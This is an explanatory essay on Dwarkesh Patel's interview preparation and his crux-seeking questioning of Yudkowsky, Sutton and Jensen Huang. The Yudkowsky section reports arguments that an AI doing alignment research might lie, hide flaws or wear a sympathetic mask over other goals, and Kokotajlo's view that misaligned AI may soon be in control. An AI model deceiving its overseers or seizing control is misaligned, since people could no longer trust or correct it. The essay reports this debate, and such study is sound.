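# How Dwarkesh Patel presses podcast guests on the claims their views of AI depend on

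## What Patel asks of an interview and how he prepares

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers, technology executives, historians and scientists at length on his show, the Dwarkesh Podcast, formerly The Lunar Society. It had more than one million YouTube subscribers by the end of 2025, according to Mercury's *Dwarkesh Patel's lessons for founders* (2025). His guests have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Core Memory's *Dwarkesh Patel Wants People to Learn Things* credits him with interviewing most of the major players in AI. He and Gavin Leech turned those conversations into a book, *The Scaling Era*.

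Patel's AI guests disagree about how soon AI will surpass people and whether anyone will be able to control it. He tends to look for the claim a guest's conclusion depends on and press it, following the guest's first answer with a specific objection. He has not published this as a rule. It is inferred from what he has written about his work and what he does in interviews, and nearly all the evidence about his preparation is his own account.

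Patel said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from 2025, that he wants the podcast to be "an epistemic tool for now". He argued that important decisions about AI are under way but that it is very easy to be wrong about them, so a background understanding of the relevant arguments comes first. As an example, he said that conversations the previous week with people from the research group Epoch had changed his mind on some fundamental points about a possible intelligence explosion.

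### What counts as a crux

A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Much of the term's popularity in AI circles comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and its "double crux" method for two people who disagree.

Suppose one person believes A, that middle school students should wear uniforms, and another believes the opposite. In its original statement of the method, CFAR tells the pair to search for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about. The first person must be willing to give up A if B turns out to be false, and the second must be willing to accept A if B turns out to be true. B might be the claim that uniforms blur class differences, because pupils can no longer judge a family's wealth from a classmate's clothes. If the supporter would still want uniforms after learning that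 they have no such effect, B is one of the supporter's reasons but not a crux.

Once they find B, both people accept the same two conditionals (if B then A, if not B then not A), but they still disagree about B, which is more concrete than A and which evidence may be able to decide. In *Double Crux*, CFAR's handbook chapter on the technique, Sabien counts agreement on the conditionals as the victory condition. Real beliefs are often messier. A person may have eight supporting claims, any five of which would be enough, and CFAR advises the pair to say so and carry on. CFAR also concedes in the handbook that the method has not been formally studied. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Double Crux* suspected that the method may work mainly because it gives people something to do other than try to win.

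Patel uses the word "crux" more loosely. In his description of his 2023 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, reproduced in the forum post *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast*, he gives timestamps for "the crux of the conversation", a stretch of almost 69 minutes in which they debate all the main reasons Patel still thought AI doom unlikely. His essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* comes closer to CFAR's sense. There the "key crux" between Patel and people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years is the definite claim that most jobs require skills specific to one company and context, and that AI has no robust, efficient way to pick them up.

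Patel (2026) opened *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, by saying that "a big crux in this conversation is just timelines". Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Whether that gap is a crux depends on the conclusion in question. Kokotajlo holds that misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, will probably be in control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. That conclusion depends on a short timeline. Erdil might not adopt it so easily even if he came to expect a short timeline, because the two men also disagreed about how well powerful AIs would treat people. Timelines were not a crux for whether society needs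 a serious plan, since Patel reports that both guests thought it did at either probability.

An interview also lacks the cooperation required by what CFAR calls the strong version of the method, in which both parties know the method and agree to use it. Patel's interviews resemble the weak version, in which only one party does and tries to improve the conversation alone. For that case, CFAR advises approaching the other person with the question "What do you see that I don't?" and revealing one's own beliefs first, since people can tell when someone is feigning good faith to draw them out.

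### A week of preparation

In the weak version, the interviewer does most of the work of finding a crux and has to know the subject well enough to guess which claims a guest's argument depends on. Patel's fullest account of how he acquires that knowledge is *How I prep for interviews* (2026), an essay dated 2 March that does not contain the word "crux". He wrote it for Mercury, a financial technology company that also sponsors the Dwarkesh Podcast. He writes that he spends about a week on each interview, though he had earlier said one to two weeks.

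Patel starts by finding out what to read, whom to talk to, and what matters most in the field. This can be frustrating, because he has to work out how to learn a subject before he can begin learning it. He then assembles a reading list in a way that depends on the guest. For a historian or an ordinary scientist, the work is long but obvious. He goes through the guest's CV, reads the books and papers, and writes down questions along the way.

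AI guests are harder to prepare for because the interesting part of the subject has no textbook yet. Patel gives the example of Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence. If an interviewer knew what the company was working on, he would know what to read, but the interview would be less worth doing. Before talking to Elon Musk about data centres in orbit, Patel built spreadsheet models and read scattered papers on radiators and sun-synchronous orbits.

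Patel learns from other people some of what textbooks leave out. He told Mercury's *Deep Dives* that before an interview with Hassabis, he would read most of DeepMind's papers from the last couple of years and speak to a dozen AI researchers. In 2024, three friends also tutored him in economics, hardware and physics. He wrote in that year's *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update* that he valued the reading lists they compiled as much as the sessions.

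As he reads, Patel looks for gaps in his own understanding. He warns that someone can get through a full week of material without grasping a basic detail that the whole subject depends on. This happened to him before his 2025 interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it according to the reward they bring.

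### The gap he found before the Sutton interview

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. In ordinary deep learning, a loss function scores that output, for instance by its distance from the right answer. Every step from a weight to the loss is known arithmetic, so an algorithm called backpropagation can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the loss. Training then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

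In reinforcement learning, the score comes from outside the network. A program wins or loses a game, and no formula connects any particular weight to the result. Patel had been reading for days before he noticed that he did not understand how the reward could determine which way to adjust each weight.

He poses the puzzle in the essay without answering it. One standard answer is the policy gradient. The network produces a probability for each available action (this set of probabilities is its policy), and the system draws one action at random according to them. How each weight affects the probability of the action drawn is again known arithmetic, so backpropagation can handle that part. The reward comes in afterwards, as a plain multiplier:

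change in a weight = step size × reward × slope of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to that weight

A toy case with two actions, left and right, and a single parameter θ illustrates the rule. The probability of going right is the sigmoid of θ, 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which equals 0.5 when θ is 0. Starting from there, the system goes right and receives a reward of 1. The slope of the log-probability of going right is one minus the current probability, or 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which raises the probability of going right to 1/(1 + e^(−0.05)), or about 0.512. The algorithm makes the rewarded action more likely without using any information about why it was rewarded.

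On average, the rule also changes θ in the right direction. If going right always earns a reward of 1 and going left always earns 0, the expected reward is the probability p of going right. Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5. A learner following that slope exactly would move θ by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The actual learner moves θ by 0.05 when it goes right and leaves it unchanged when it goes left. Each happens half the time, so the average move is also 0.025.

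The method gives up precision. If a system takes a thousand actions before it receives a single reward, the simplest version multiplies the adjustments for all thousand by that reward, whether the actions were good or bad. It takes many repetitions to separate the good actions from the bad. An interviewer who has worked this through can ask an RL researcher how a system could learn from rare rewards, and can tell whether the answer addresses the difficulty.

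### Making the material stick

Remembering what he has learned is a separate problem for Patel. He finds it "kind of tragic" how little he now knows about the topics of old episodes compared with what he once knew. He therefore uses spaced repetition, writing flashcards and loading them into Anki or Mochi, programs that quiz him on them over years. In *AMA* Patel said he regretted every episode he had prepared without cards, because the insights had faded. He added that the more immediate benefit is that the cards help him consolidate material while he is still studying, and that without this he feels like a general retaking the same hill each day.

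He also tries to form a "hot take", a view of his own that forces him to fit the evidence together. He explains some of these privately to a friend and publishes others. For example, he published his preparation for the Musk interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in February 2026 as "Notes on Space GPUs". In the 2024 progress update, he wrote that perhaps he should spend the two weeks writing up his answer to the most interesting question in the guest's field, and then ask the guest to explain "why I'm a total moron". He thought his AI interviews had become far better after he published an essay on scaling.

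Patel did something close to the 2024 idea in November 2026. He had published an essay predicting that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would arrive by 2030. On 24 November he answered his critics one by one in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Three days later, in the discussion with Kokotajlo and Erdil, he reminded his guests that he had already argued that superintelligence would come soon, and asked Erdil why he thought it unlikely. So Erdil had a stated position to answer, and listeners could look up the argument behind it.

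Patel thinks the most valuable exercise is to build the key idea from scratch. For AI research that means writing the code, because a program will not run until its author understands how the parts fit together. Before interviewing Sutskever, he implemented a transformer, the network design behind today's large language models (LLMs). When a subject can't be expressed in code, he uses spreadsheets and blog posts, which he considers poorer substitutes.

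### Blind spot or confusion

Anyone who prepares objections to an expert in a week may mistake their own confusion for a hole in the expert's argument. Patel has used LLMs to check for this. In *Dwarkesh Patel's Quest to Learn Everything*, Shipper reports that, as of July 2024, Patel uploaded books and papers from the guest's field to Claude, Anthropic's model, and questioned it as he read. This helped him discern whether he had "found a blind spot in their thinking" or was merely "confused by their ideas". When Claude could not clear up a difficulty, he kept the question for the guest, as he did with one for the geneticist David Reich.

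The method can mislead him, because a model can obscure a good objection with a fluent wrong answer or fail on a question that any specialist would settle in a sentence. Models have improved enormously since 2024, so a question that a model can't answer today is probably a better find than it was then. Patel's later statements show that he still relies on models, though for more basic help. In the March 2026 essay he describes sending an LLM a stream of simple queries, asking why something is so or what a paragraph means, and he does not mention testing for blind spots. An advertisement in the Dwarkesh Podcast's notes describes him preparing for another guest, Reiner Pope, with his internet connection off and a small Google model running on his laptop.

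### In the room

Patel writes in the preparation essay that the podcast has trained him to avoid making assertions. Instead, he invites the guest to make a point so that he can push back or ask for clarification. The habit is so strong that friends have told him an ordinary conversation with him feels like an interview. He describes himself as "extremely impatient with vague and banal points" and credits that impatience for questions specific enough to draw out concrete answers.

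This is in tension with his plan of putting his own view to the guest and asking what is wrong with it, but in practice he does both, and they can serve the same purpose. He told Mercury in 2025 that experts forget how much they know by intuition, so a counterexample can bring out what they mean even when they see at once that it is naive. He doesn't have to believe the counterexample himself, and he has defended playing devil's advocate, or arguing a position to test the opposite one.

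Patel's reading helps him mostly with follow-up questions. While interviewing Reich, he recalled an obscure footnote from the geneticist's work, and the conversation turned to the evolutionary timeline of the human genome. He said he would not have known about the footnote if he had only skimmed Reich's book the day before.

Patel writes that a week or two of preparation is usually enough to "elicit insights from a world-expert", even when he does not have those insights himself. He thinks it is much easier to learn to ask interesting questions about a field than to practise in it. He is therefore better placed to notice that a guest has not answered an objection than to judge whether a confident technical answer is correct.

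## Testing a researcher's theory: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Sutton

A guest who has spent decades on a theory has usually heard the obvious objections. Patel argued at length with two such guests, Eliezer Yudkowsky in April 2023 and Richard Sutton in September 2025.

Yudkowsky has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. He expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone, and the day before the recording, *Time* published his call for a moratorium on further AI training runs. In the description of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Patel says he spent the episode's four hours and three minutes trying to think of reasons why AI might not kill us all, while Yudkowsky explained why Patel was wrong.

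### Whether evolution produced aligned humans

Yudkowsky argues that training a mind towards a target doesn't make it want that target. His main example is evolution, which selected people only for passing on their genes. People acquired many other desires that used to help them do that, but as their options grow, they satisfy those desires in ways that don't, such as using condoms and eating ice cream. He expects an AI trained to predict text to similarly end up with some strange goal related to its training, and to pursue it at our expense once it has enough options.

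Patel objected that the example supports the opposite conclusion. People already live in an environment very different from the one they evolved in, yet most of them still want children, have them and care for their relatives. He called this "evidence for hope".

Yudkowsky replied that people want children, which is different from wanting copies of their DNA. He thought many parents would agree to replace their children's DNA with some other material, and rewrite all the information in it, if this made the children healthier and brighter, especially once their friends had done it. Patel said he would accept but thought most people would refuse. Since nobody knows, he said, he and Yudkowsky should go by what people do now. Yudkowsky compared this to concluding that the year will never be 2024 because it never has been before.

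The reply answers part of the objection. A parent who wants children and a parent who wants gene copies behave alike until they have to choose between the two, so the fact that people still have children doesn't show which they want. Patel had also conceded that evolution would favor fewer condoms and more sperm banks, which is some present-day evidence against his view.

They made less progress on how much the divergence matters. Patel later said that an AI as close to its training target as people are to theirs might make for a very good world. Yudkowsky asked how maximizing text prediction could produce a good world, and Patel answered that developers would add further training. More than three hours in, they returned to the DNA offer and considered putting it to a Twitter poll. Yudkowsky pointed out that the respondents would be limited to those of his followers willing to read a 4,000-character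 question.

### Checking an AI's alignment research

Patel also hoped that AI systems of roughly human ability could do alignment research for us. He said that in most fields, verifying an answer is much easier than generating one.

Yudkowsky accepted this for most fields but said that alignment is an exception. In other fields, people can try an answer out or already know what a good one looks like. If an AI predicts how a protein folds, a laboratory can check with crystallography. But the decisive test of a method for aligning a superintelligence comes when the system is already powerful enough to kill the people testing it. A method can pass every earlier test on weaker systems and still fail that one. He added that people had been unable for ten years to decide whether he or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was right, even though both were honest humans, whereas an AI might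 be lying.

Patel tried several ways round this:

- He suggested that concrete proposals, written as pseudocode, would be easier to compare than the two men's general arguments. Yudkowsky replied that the code would not show what happens once the system becomes dangerously smart.
- He suggested asking the AI for a mathematical proof that its method works. Yudkowsky said that anyone able to state the theorem would already have solved nearly all of the problem.
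- When Patel proposed that the AI supply the theorem too, Yudkowsky answered that people would then be trusting its informal explanation of what the theorem meant.
- Patel's last suggestion was to publish the proposal and let everyone attack it. Yudkowsky said the field had worked that way for 20 years and had mostly failed to tell good ideas from bad.

Yudkowsky answered this objection more fully than Patel's others. He explained why checking is usually easy and why that explanation doesn't apply here. He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, because people can verify its results. Patel didn't ask how much useful, checkable work of that kind an AI could do, which was an obvious follow-up.

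Patel also wasn't prepared for all of Yudkowsky's arguments. He asked why an AI of about human ability could hide a flaw in its proposal. Yudkowsky answered with logical decision theory, his own account of how agents that can predict one another's reasoning might cooperate without communicating. Patel said he couldn't evaluate that, and Yudkowsky said he had hoped Patel had already done so. Patel then gave the example of Robert Oppenheimer, a very clever man who was given a task and carried it out. Yudkowsky said Oppenheimer had no option that would have got him much more of what he wanted, whereas an AI asked to design a superintelligence would have one. They repeated these positions with variations until Patel said they were going in circles.

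### A theory with one prediction

Patel's most persistent complaint was that Yudkowsky's theory makes one extreme prediction and no others that could test it. He imagined an economist who forecasts the collapse of civilisation within ten years but can't name anything that will happen first. Patel would want to see some smaller predictions come true before believing the large one.

Yudkowsky replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone playing Go against the program AlphaGo can expect to lose without knowing a single move in advance. He denied that his forecast needed a detailed theory, and illustrated this with a lottery in which one of a million tickets wins. A ticket holder who treats "win" and "lose" as equally likely puts the chance of winning at 1/2, while one who treats all the tickets as equally likely puts it at 1/1,000,000. Both admit ignorance,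 but they spread probability over different sets of possibilities. Yudkowsky spreads it over the goals an AI might have. He thinks hardly any of those goals are best served by a universe with humans in it, so he puts almost all the probability on outcomes without them.

This explains how a confident forecast can come out of ignorance, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky has chosen the right set of possibilities. Every ticket in a lottery is equally likely to win, whereas training may heavily favour some goals over others, and Patel pointed out that we know the training data and the loss function. Patel gave at least a 10% chance that a system trained on human text would be sympathetic to human motives. Yudkowsky thought training was much more likely to produce a sympathetic mask than a sympathetic system behind it. He asked Patel to name one goal that human flourishing would best satisfy.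 Patel suggested that an AI might keep us as we keep animals in a zoo, then withdrew the word "zoo".

Yudkowsky had made a dated forecast. He and Christiano looked for an event on which their views differed, and chose an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. Models had done it by the time Patel interviewed Sutton. Because Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely, a listener who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's model by two to one. The result is evidence about how fast AI improves, but hardly any evidence about what goals AI systems will have.

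### What the earlier hours added

Patel told listeners to start at 2:35:00 if they wanted the crux. Yudkowsky had named his own crux an hour and seven minutes in, which was whether anyone could show him a way to verify an alignment scheme proposed by an alien mind that might be lying. Listeners who started where Patel suggested would also miss the Oppenheimer argument and the first exchange about human evolution.

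The later part of the conversation is better organised. Patel went through his remaining reasons for doubt and said that if any one of them were true, doom would be much less likely. His doubt therefore didn't depend on any single reason, because he could lose one and still have the rest. His first was distrust of arguments from first principles that reach wild conclusions. Yudkowsky asked whether he expected intelligent things designing other intelligent things to replace, in the long run, a world of things that copy themselves. Patel said he did, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the same distrust would rule out that prediction too. Patel called this "actually a really good point" and moved on to his next reason.

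Patel got a more surprising answer when he asked about a hopeful scenario in which AI helps to enhance human intelligence and the enhanced humans then solve alignment. He wanted to know why this didn't raise the odds of survival even to 1%. Yudkowsky said the chance of it working technically was above 1%, and possibly above 10% if humanity tried in just the right way, but he didn't expect humanity to try. Much of his pessimism about this route turned out to be about governments and companies, though the previous three hours had mostly been about what AI systems would want.

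Listeners disagreed about how well this worked. One commenter in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a thread on the forum The Motte, had just heard Yudkowsky on the economics podcast EconTalk and called it a train wreck. Yudkowsky had asked the host, Russ Roberts, to explain why AI would not kill everyone, then found fault with his answers. The commenter thought the Patel interview was much better, mostly because Patel knew more and asked better questions. In the comments under *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast*, one reader liked the point about choosing what to be ignorant over, while another wished Yudkowsky had spent the time on a proper paper with definitions and references that people could attack. A listener who circulated the transcript had learned Yudkowsky's views from it faster than from his essays, but hoped he would face more knowledgeable opponents.

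Patel has since moved towards Yudkowsky on the speed of progress. In 2023 he suggested that progress might slow down a lot once AI was slightly above human level. He also doubted that models needing billion-dollar training runs could easily improve themselves. He now expects superintelligence by 2030 and defends the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. People still disagree about what goals such systems would have, as the discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil showed.

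### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that make better use of growing computing power eventually outperform AI methods built on human knowledge. Sutton thinks LLMs are a dead end, although many people cite his essay in favour of making them ever larger.

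Patel opened *Richard Sutton* by asking what people accustomed to LLMs were missing. Sutton answered that an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, while an animal or a reinforcement learning system acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Learning this way provides a standard of success, because the right action is the one that brings reward. According to Sutton, an LLM in conversation has no such standard. It gets no feedback on what the right reply would have been, and it doesn't change if the user responds unexpectedly.

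Patel argued that imitation makes reinforcement learning possible. Under the policy gradient rule, a system that never succeeds always gets a reward of zero, so it never improves. Suppose a problem has one correct answer, 20 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that LLMs read and write), and the model has 50,000 tokens to choose from. An untrained model picking at random would hit the answer about once in 10^94 attempts. A model that has learned from human text might hit it once in a hundred, and training can then reinforce the successes. Patel pointed to the olympiad gold as a result of this approach.

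Sutton granted that a system solving maths problems can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics closer to planning, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He answered most directly when Patel asked again why LLMs were the wrong place to start. Starting from human knowledge never has to be bad, he said, but in practice it always has been, perhaps because researchers get locked into that approach.

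That reply moves the argument from principle to history. Patel asked what the scalable method was and then brought up children. He could have asked instead whether the history is so uniform.

### The same words with different meanings

Patel said that children begin by imitating. "No, of course not," Sutton replied. They spent the next several minutes on whether infants copy their mothers' mouths, whether school counts as training data and whether animals ever learn from examples of correct behaviour. Pressing works when a guest's "no" rejects the claim the interviewer has in mind. Here the two men meant different things by "imitating", so Sutton gave the same denial each time Patel repeated the claim.

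| Word | Sutton's use | Patel's use |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An outcome a system tries to bring about in the world | Whatever training rewards, including predicting the next token |
| Prediction | An expectation about events that a learner revises when it turns out wrong | Also a model's guess at the next token, or its answer when asked what a user will say |
| Imitation | Learning from examples of the exact action to take | Copying what other people say and do, including skills passed down over generations |
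| Intelligence | The ability to achieve goals, most of which humans share with squirrels | Whatever lets humans reach the moon and make semiconductors |

Some of these differences mattered little. Patel soon accepted that next-token prediction was "not a goal about the external world" and asked about reinforcement learning instead. On imitation, he described how Arctic hunters learn to kill and prepare seals, a process so long and dangerous that nobody could reason it out alone. Sutton said he thought about that the same way but, unlike Patel, considered imitation a small addition to trial and error.

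The difference over intelligence mattered more because it determined which evidence each man thought relevant. Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, but Patel wanted to explain what humans can do that squirrels can't. One forum commenter thought they had talked past each other because Patel was thinking of science, mathematics and engineering while Sutton was thinking of infants. The commenter thought the interview would have been more productive had that come out early. Infants came up after 13 minutes and squirrels after 19, by which time the two had already discussed world models, prediction and goals.

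One other listener called the interview unusually good, largely because Patel and Sutton disagreed so often, and another enjoyed it for its awkwardness. A harsher commenter wrote that Patel had missed a basic point throughout and had no business arguing with a world-class expert. Sutton seemed less interested in arguing than Patel was. When Sutton said they were sharing their different ways of thinking and "not arguing", Patel replied, "I think argument is useful."

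### Patel's second attempt

On 4 October 2025 Patel released an 11-minute monologue, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025). He said he now understood Sutton's perspective much better than he had during the interview, and apologised for any remaining errors. He then gave the strongest version of Sutton's view he could.

The argument starts from how LLMs use computing power. Most of the computation goes into running a model after training, when it learns nothing. Training is inefficient, requiring the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience, and the data comes from people and will run out. Humans build even the tasks used for reinforcement learning. Since LLMs can't learn on the job, they will need a new architecture. A system with that architecture could learn continually without a separate training phase, which would make today's approach obsolete.

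Patel still disagreed with Sutton's treatment of imitation and reinforcement learning as opposites. Patel called imitation "short horizon RL", in which each episode lasts for one token. The mathematics partly supports him. Let p be the probability a model gives to the token that comes next in the text. Ordinary training moves the weights along the slope of log p. Now suppose that the model instead draws a token at random from its predictions and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. It then makes the same move, but only on the fraction p of draws that match, so the average move has the same direction and is p times as large. When p is 0.001, reinforcement learning is a thousand times slower on average, because the model has to draw the right token by chance instead of being trained on it directly.

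The comparison leaves out Sutton's claim in the interview that predicting a token has no influence on what comes next. Patel thought that whether to call a model of human speech a "world model" was a semantic question, and that it mattered more whether the model helps a system learn from real results.

He also now had an answer to Sutton's claim about history. AlphaGo learned first from human games and still became superhuman. AlphaZero, which started from scratch, was better but used much more compute. So starting with human data isn't necessarily harmful, even if it eventually proves unnecessary. Patel borrowed a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, who had likened training text to fossil fuel. Fossil fuel will run out, but industrial society couldn't have reached solar panels without it.

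Agreeing on definitions first would probably have achieved some of this during the interview. Patel tried it once, 37 minutes in, when he said he might be using "generalisation" differently. Sutton explained that a system generalises well if it picks a good solution when several would fit, so finding the only possible solution doesn't count. Patel then offered an example that fit this definition, saying that coding models increasingly choose program designs that developers like, out of many that would work. Sutton replied that nothing in the algorithms causes this and that researchers adjust the systems until it happens. They still disagreed, but now about what causes good generalisation. Clarifying "goal" and "imitation" in the same way might have saved ten minutes. It would not have produced the AlphaGo argument, which took further thought. Patel made that argument alone, so Sutton had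 no chance to answer it or to say whether he accepted the steelman.

By the end of the monologue, Patel's and Sutton's views were closer than the interview suggests. Patel expected LLMs to reach human-level general intelligence first, and then to build systems that would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that another age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Models have become far more capable since then, which favours Patel's view that LLMs were a good place to start. Sutton's larger prediction, that systems learning continually from experience will replace LLMs, remains open.

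## When a guest will not concede the point: Jensen Huang on selling chips to China

Yudkowsky and Sutton had theories to defend, but Jensen Huang also had a business to defend when Patel interviewed him in April 2026. He was then chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the leading chips for training and running AI models. He resigned that November after 33 years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*).

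In *Jensen Huang*, Patel and Huang spent 37.5 of 103 minutes on export controls, the government rules that limit which goods companies may sell abroad. The United States uses them to keep China from getting the best AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. Smith (2026) writes in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that there is very little debate about the machines. Patel and Huang argued about the chips.

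Huang had appeared on more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since the export controls began in October 2022, and almost none really raised the subject of chips or China, according to ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*. One of his hosts was John Hamre, a former US deputy secretary of defense who runs a national security think tank. Hamre joked about his own brain scan but asked no direct question about export controls.

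### The two arguments

Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced a few days earlier and was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, for 27 years. Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if Chinese labs had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

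Patel argued that any added compute helps. He said American labs have more of it, so they reach dangerous abilities first and can give companies time to repair their software, as Anthropic was doing. Compute also limits how many copies of a model can run, and a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. He cited estimates that China has a tenth as much compute as the US, and added that the heads of Chinese AI companies say a lack of compute is what holds them back.

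Huang first answered that China already has enough computing capacity. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary capacity, and that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, employs half its AI researchers and has abundant energy. To prevent attacks, he wanted American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for.

He also argued that the United States would lose its hold on developers by leaving the Chinese market. Developers who couldn't buy Nvidia's chips would write their software for chips from Huawei, its Chinese rival. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to use, and Huang expected buyers in the Middle East and the global south to choose whatever hardware runs those models best.

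The 60% figure counts chips. Patel replied using the measure that matters for AI, which is how much arithmetic the chips can do. Alec Stapp, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, called this exchange the key moment of the debate and said it showed why interviewers need some technical knowledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, his point-by-point commentary on the interview.

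### Whether China can make up the difference

Huang replied that China could connect more of its weaker chips together. Huawei's manufacturer is stuck at the older "7-nanometre" generation of chipmaking because export controls keep it from getting the machines for finer circuits. Patel said that Huawei's 910C chip had a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200. "They use twice as many," Huang said. He thought China could do this because it had so much energy that some data centres stood empty with the power already connected.

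Patel saw that this helps the case for controls. A country can run out of either chips or electricity, so its usable compute is roughly:

the smaller of (chips × compute per chip) and (electricity × compute per unit of electricity)

According to Huang, electricity is the limit in the United States, and chips can't be the limit in China. But if Chinese data centres are empty for lack of chips, every chip Nvidia sells there adds its full computing power to China's total. Suppose China had a million 910Cs and plenty of spare electricity. Adding 500,000 H200s, each worth two or three 910Cs, would at least double its compute.

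Huang could answer this objection only if Huawei can make as many chips as China wants, so that Nvidia's chips would replace Huawei's instead of adding to them. Patel asked how many Huawei had shipped. Huang said "millions". Patel had no figure to dispute this, and said he didn't know the memory bandwidth numbers offhand either. Mowshowitz reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford later put the share of Chinese demand Huawei could meet at between 1% and 4%. If that is right, Nvidia's sales would mostly add to China's supply.

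Patel had reached the same limit in the first hour. He asked how the industry could keep doubling its output of the machines that print advanced chips, and Huang said no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years. Patel replied that other guests had told him the opposite and that he didn't have the technical knowledge to judge. "The beautiful thing is you're talking to the expert," Huang said, and Patel moved on to his next topic.

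### Looking for the crux

Patel tried several times to say what the disagreement came down to.

| Patel's proposal | Huang's reply |
|---|---|
| The crux is how selling chips now helps the US win in the long term. Tesla and Apple sold well in China without locking buyers in. | Computing platforms are much harder to switch than cars, and expecting to lose the market anyway is a "loser attitude". |
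| Patel begins to name the crux again. | The crux is that Patel argues from extremes. |
| The crux is whether the benefit is worth the cost. Does Huang accept that there is a potential cost? | The potential cost is that the US gives up the world's second-largest market. |
| The argument hinges on whether buyers abroad would run Chinese models on 7-nanometre chips when Nvidia offers far more advanced ones. | Chip design and software matter more than the manufacturing process, and China won't stay at 7 nanometres. |

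Patel offered to change the subject after Huang's first reply, a little past the halfway point. Huang told him, "You don't have to move on. I'm enjoying it."

Neither man responded to these proposals by saying what would change his mind, which is the strict test of a crux. Patel's point about Tesla and Apple probably couldn't have changed Huang's mind. "If we lose it, we lose it," Huang said later of the Chinese market. "But why do we concede it?" He wanted Nvidia to compete there even if it might fail, so showing that Chinese buyers would eventually leave would not have persuaded him.

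Asking Huang to accept that there was a downside to the sales had a different weakness, because he could have agreed and still favoured them. Huang had also asked Patel to acknowledge that any extra sale by the American technology industry is beneficial, and Patel had declined.

Patel's last proposal was much better because it stated a condition that has to hold for Chinese hardware to become the world's standard, and evidence from export markets could show whether it does. Huang answered that between Hopper and Blackwell, two generations of Nvidia chips, the transistors improved by about 75% while the whole system became 50 times better, so a company with clever engineers might overcome poor manufacturing. But Huang had earlier said that China's 7-nanometre chips are "essentially Hopper", which by his own figures puts them a long way behind. Patel didn't point this out. He let Huang finish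 and moved on to another subject.

Huang predicted that in a few years the United States would want to export its AI technology to India, Africa and Southeast Asia, and would find that its own policy had lost it the Chinese market for nothing. He wanted to repeat the conversation with Patel when that happened. Patel could have asked what Huang would conclude if American hardware was still dominant by then.

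### What came after the offer to move on

Patel and Huang repeated themselves for some of the 37 minutes. Patel twice compared compute to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which nobody wants to send abroad. Huang called the analogy "lousy" the first time. The second time, he said that Nvidia makes a chip and that China could make one itself. The comparison was easier for him to dispute than the claim about cyberattacks. They also argued repeatedly about whether AI companies can move their models between different makers' chips. Patel said that Anthropic runs its models on three kinds, and Huang said that this takes a lot of work.

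Patel made his best challenge after offering to move on. He said Huang seemed to be making "two different statements". One was that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are much better. The other was that China would do exactly the same things without them. Patel asked how both could be true.

Huang said it was obvious, since people with no better choice take the one they have. Patel replied that better chips mean more compute, and more compute means a better model. Huang answered that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program, and added, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He said the United States would benefit because developers would keep working with American technology.

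Both statements can be true. A buyer might prefer Nvidia for its software even if enough Huawei chips could do the same work. But that doesn't fit Huang's earlier claim that Chinese researchers had found such clever algorithms because they were "limited in compute". Smith noticed this too, and asked why AI companies pay Nvidia so much if more cheap old chips would serve them as well.

Huang changed position most clearly when he said "So what?" He had begun by saying that China had all the compute it needed. Now he accepted that Nvidia would be sending it more and argued that the benefit justified it. Patel drew this out by putting two of Huang's claims side by side. When Patel then asked directly whether Huang acknowledged a potential downside, Huang spoke at length about the downsides of not selling.

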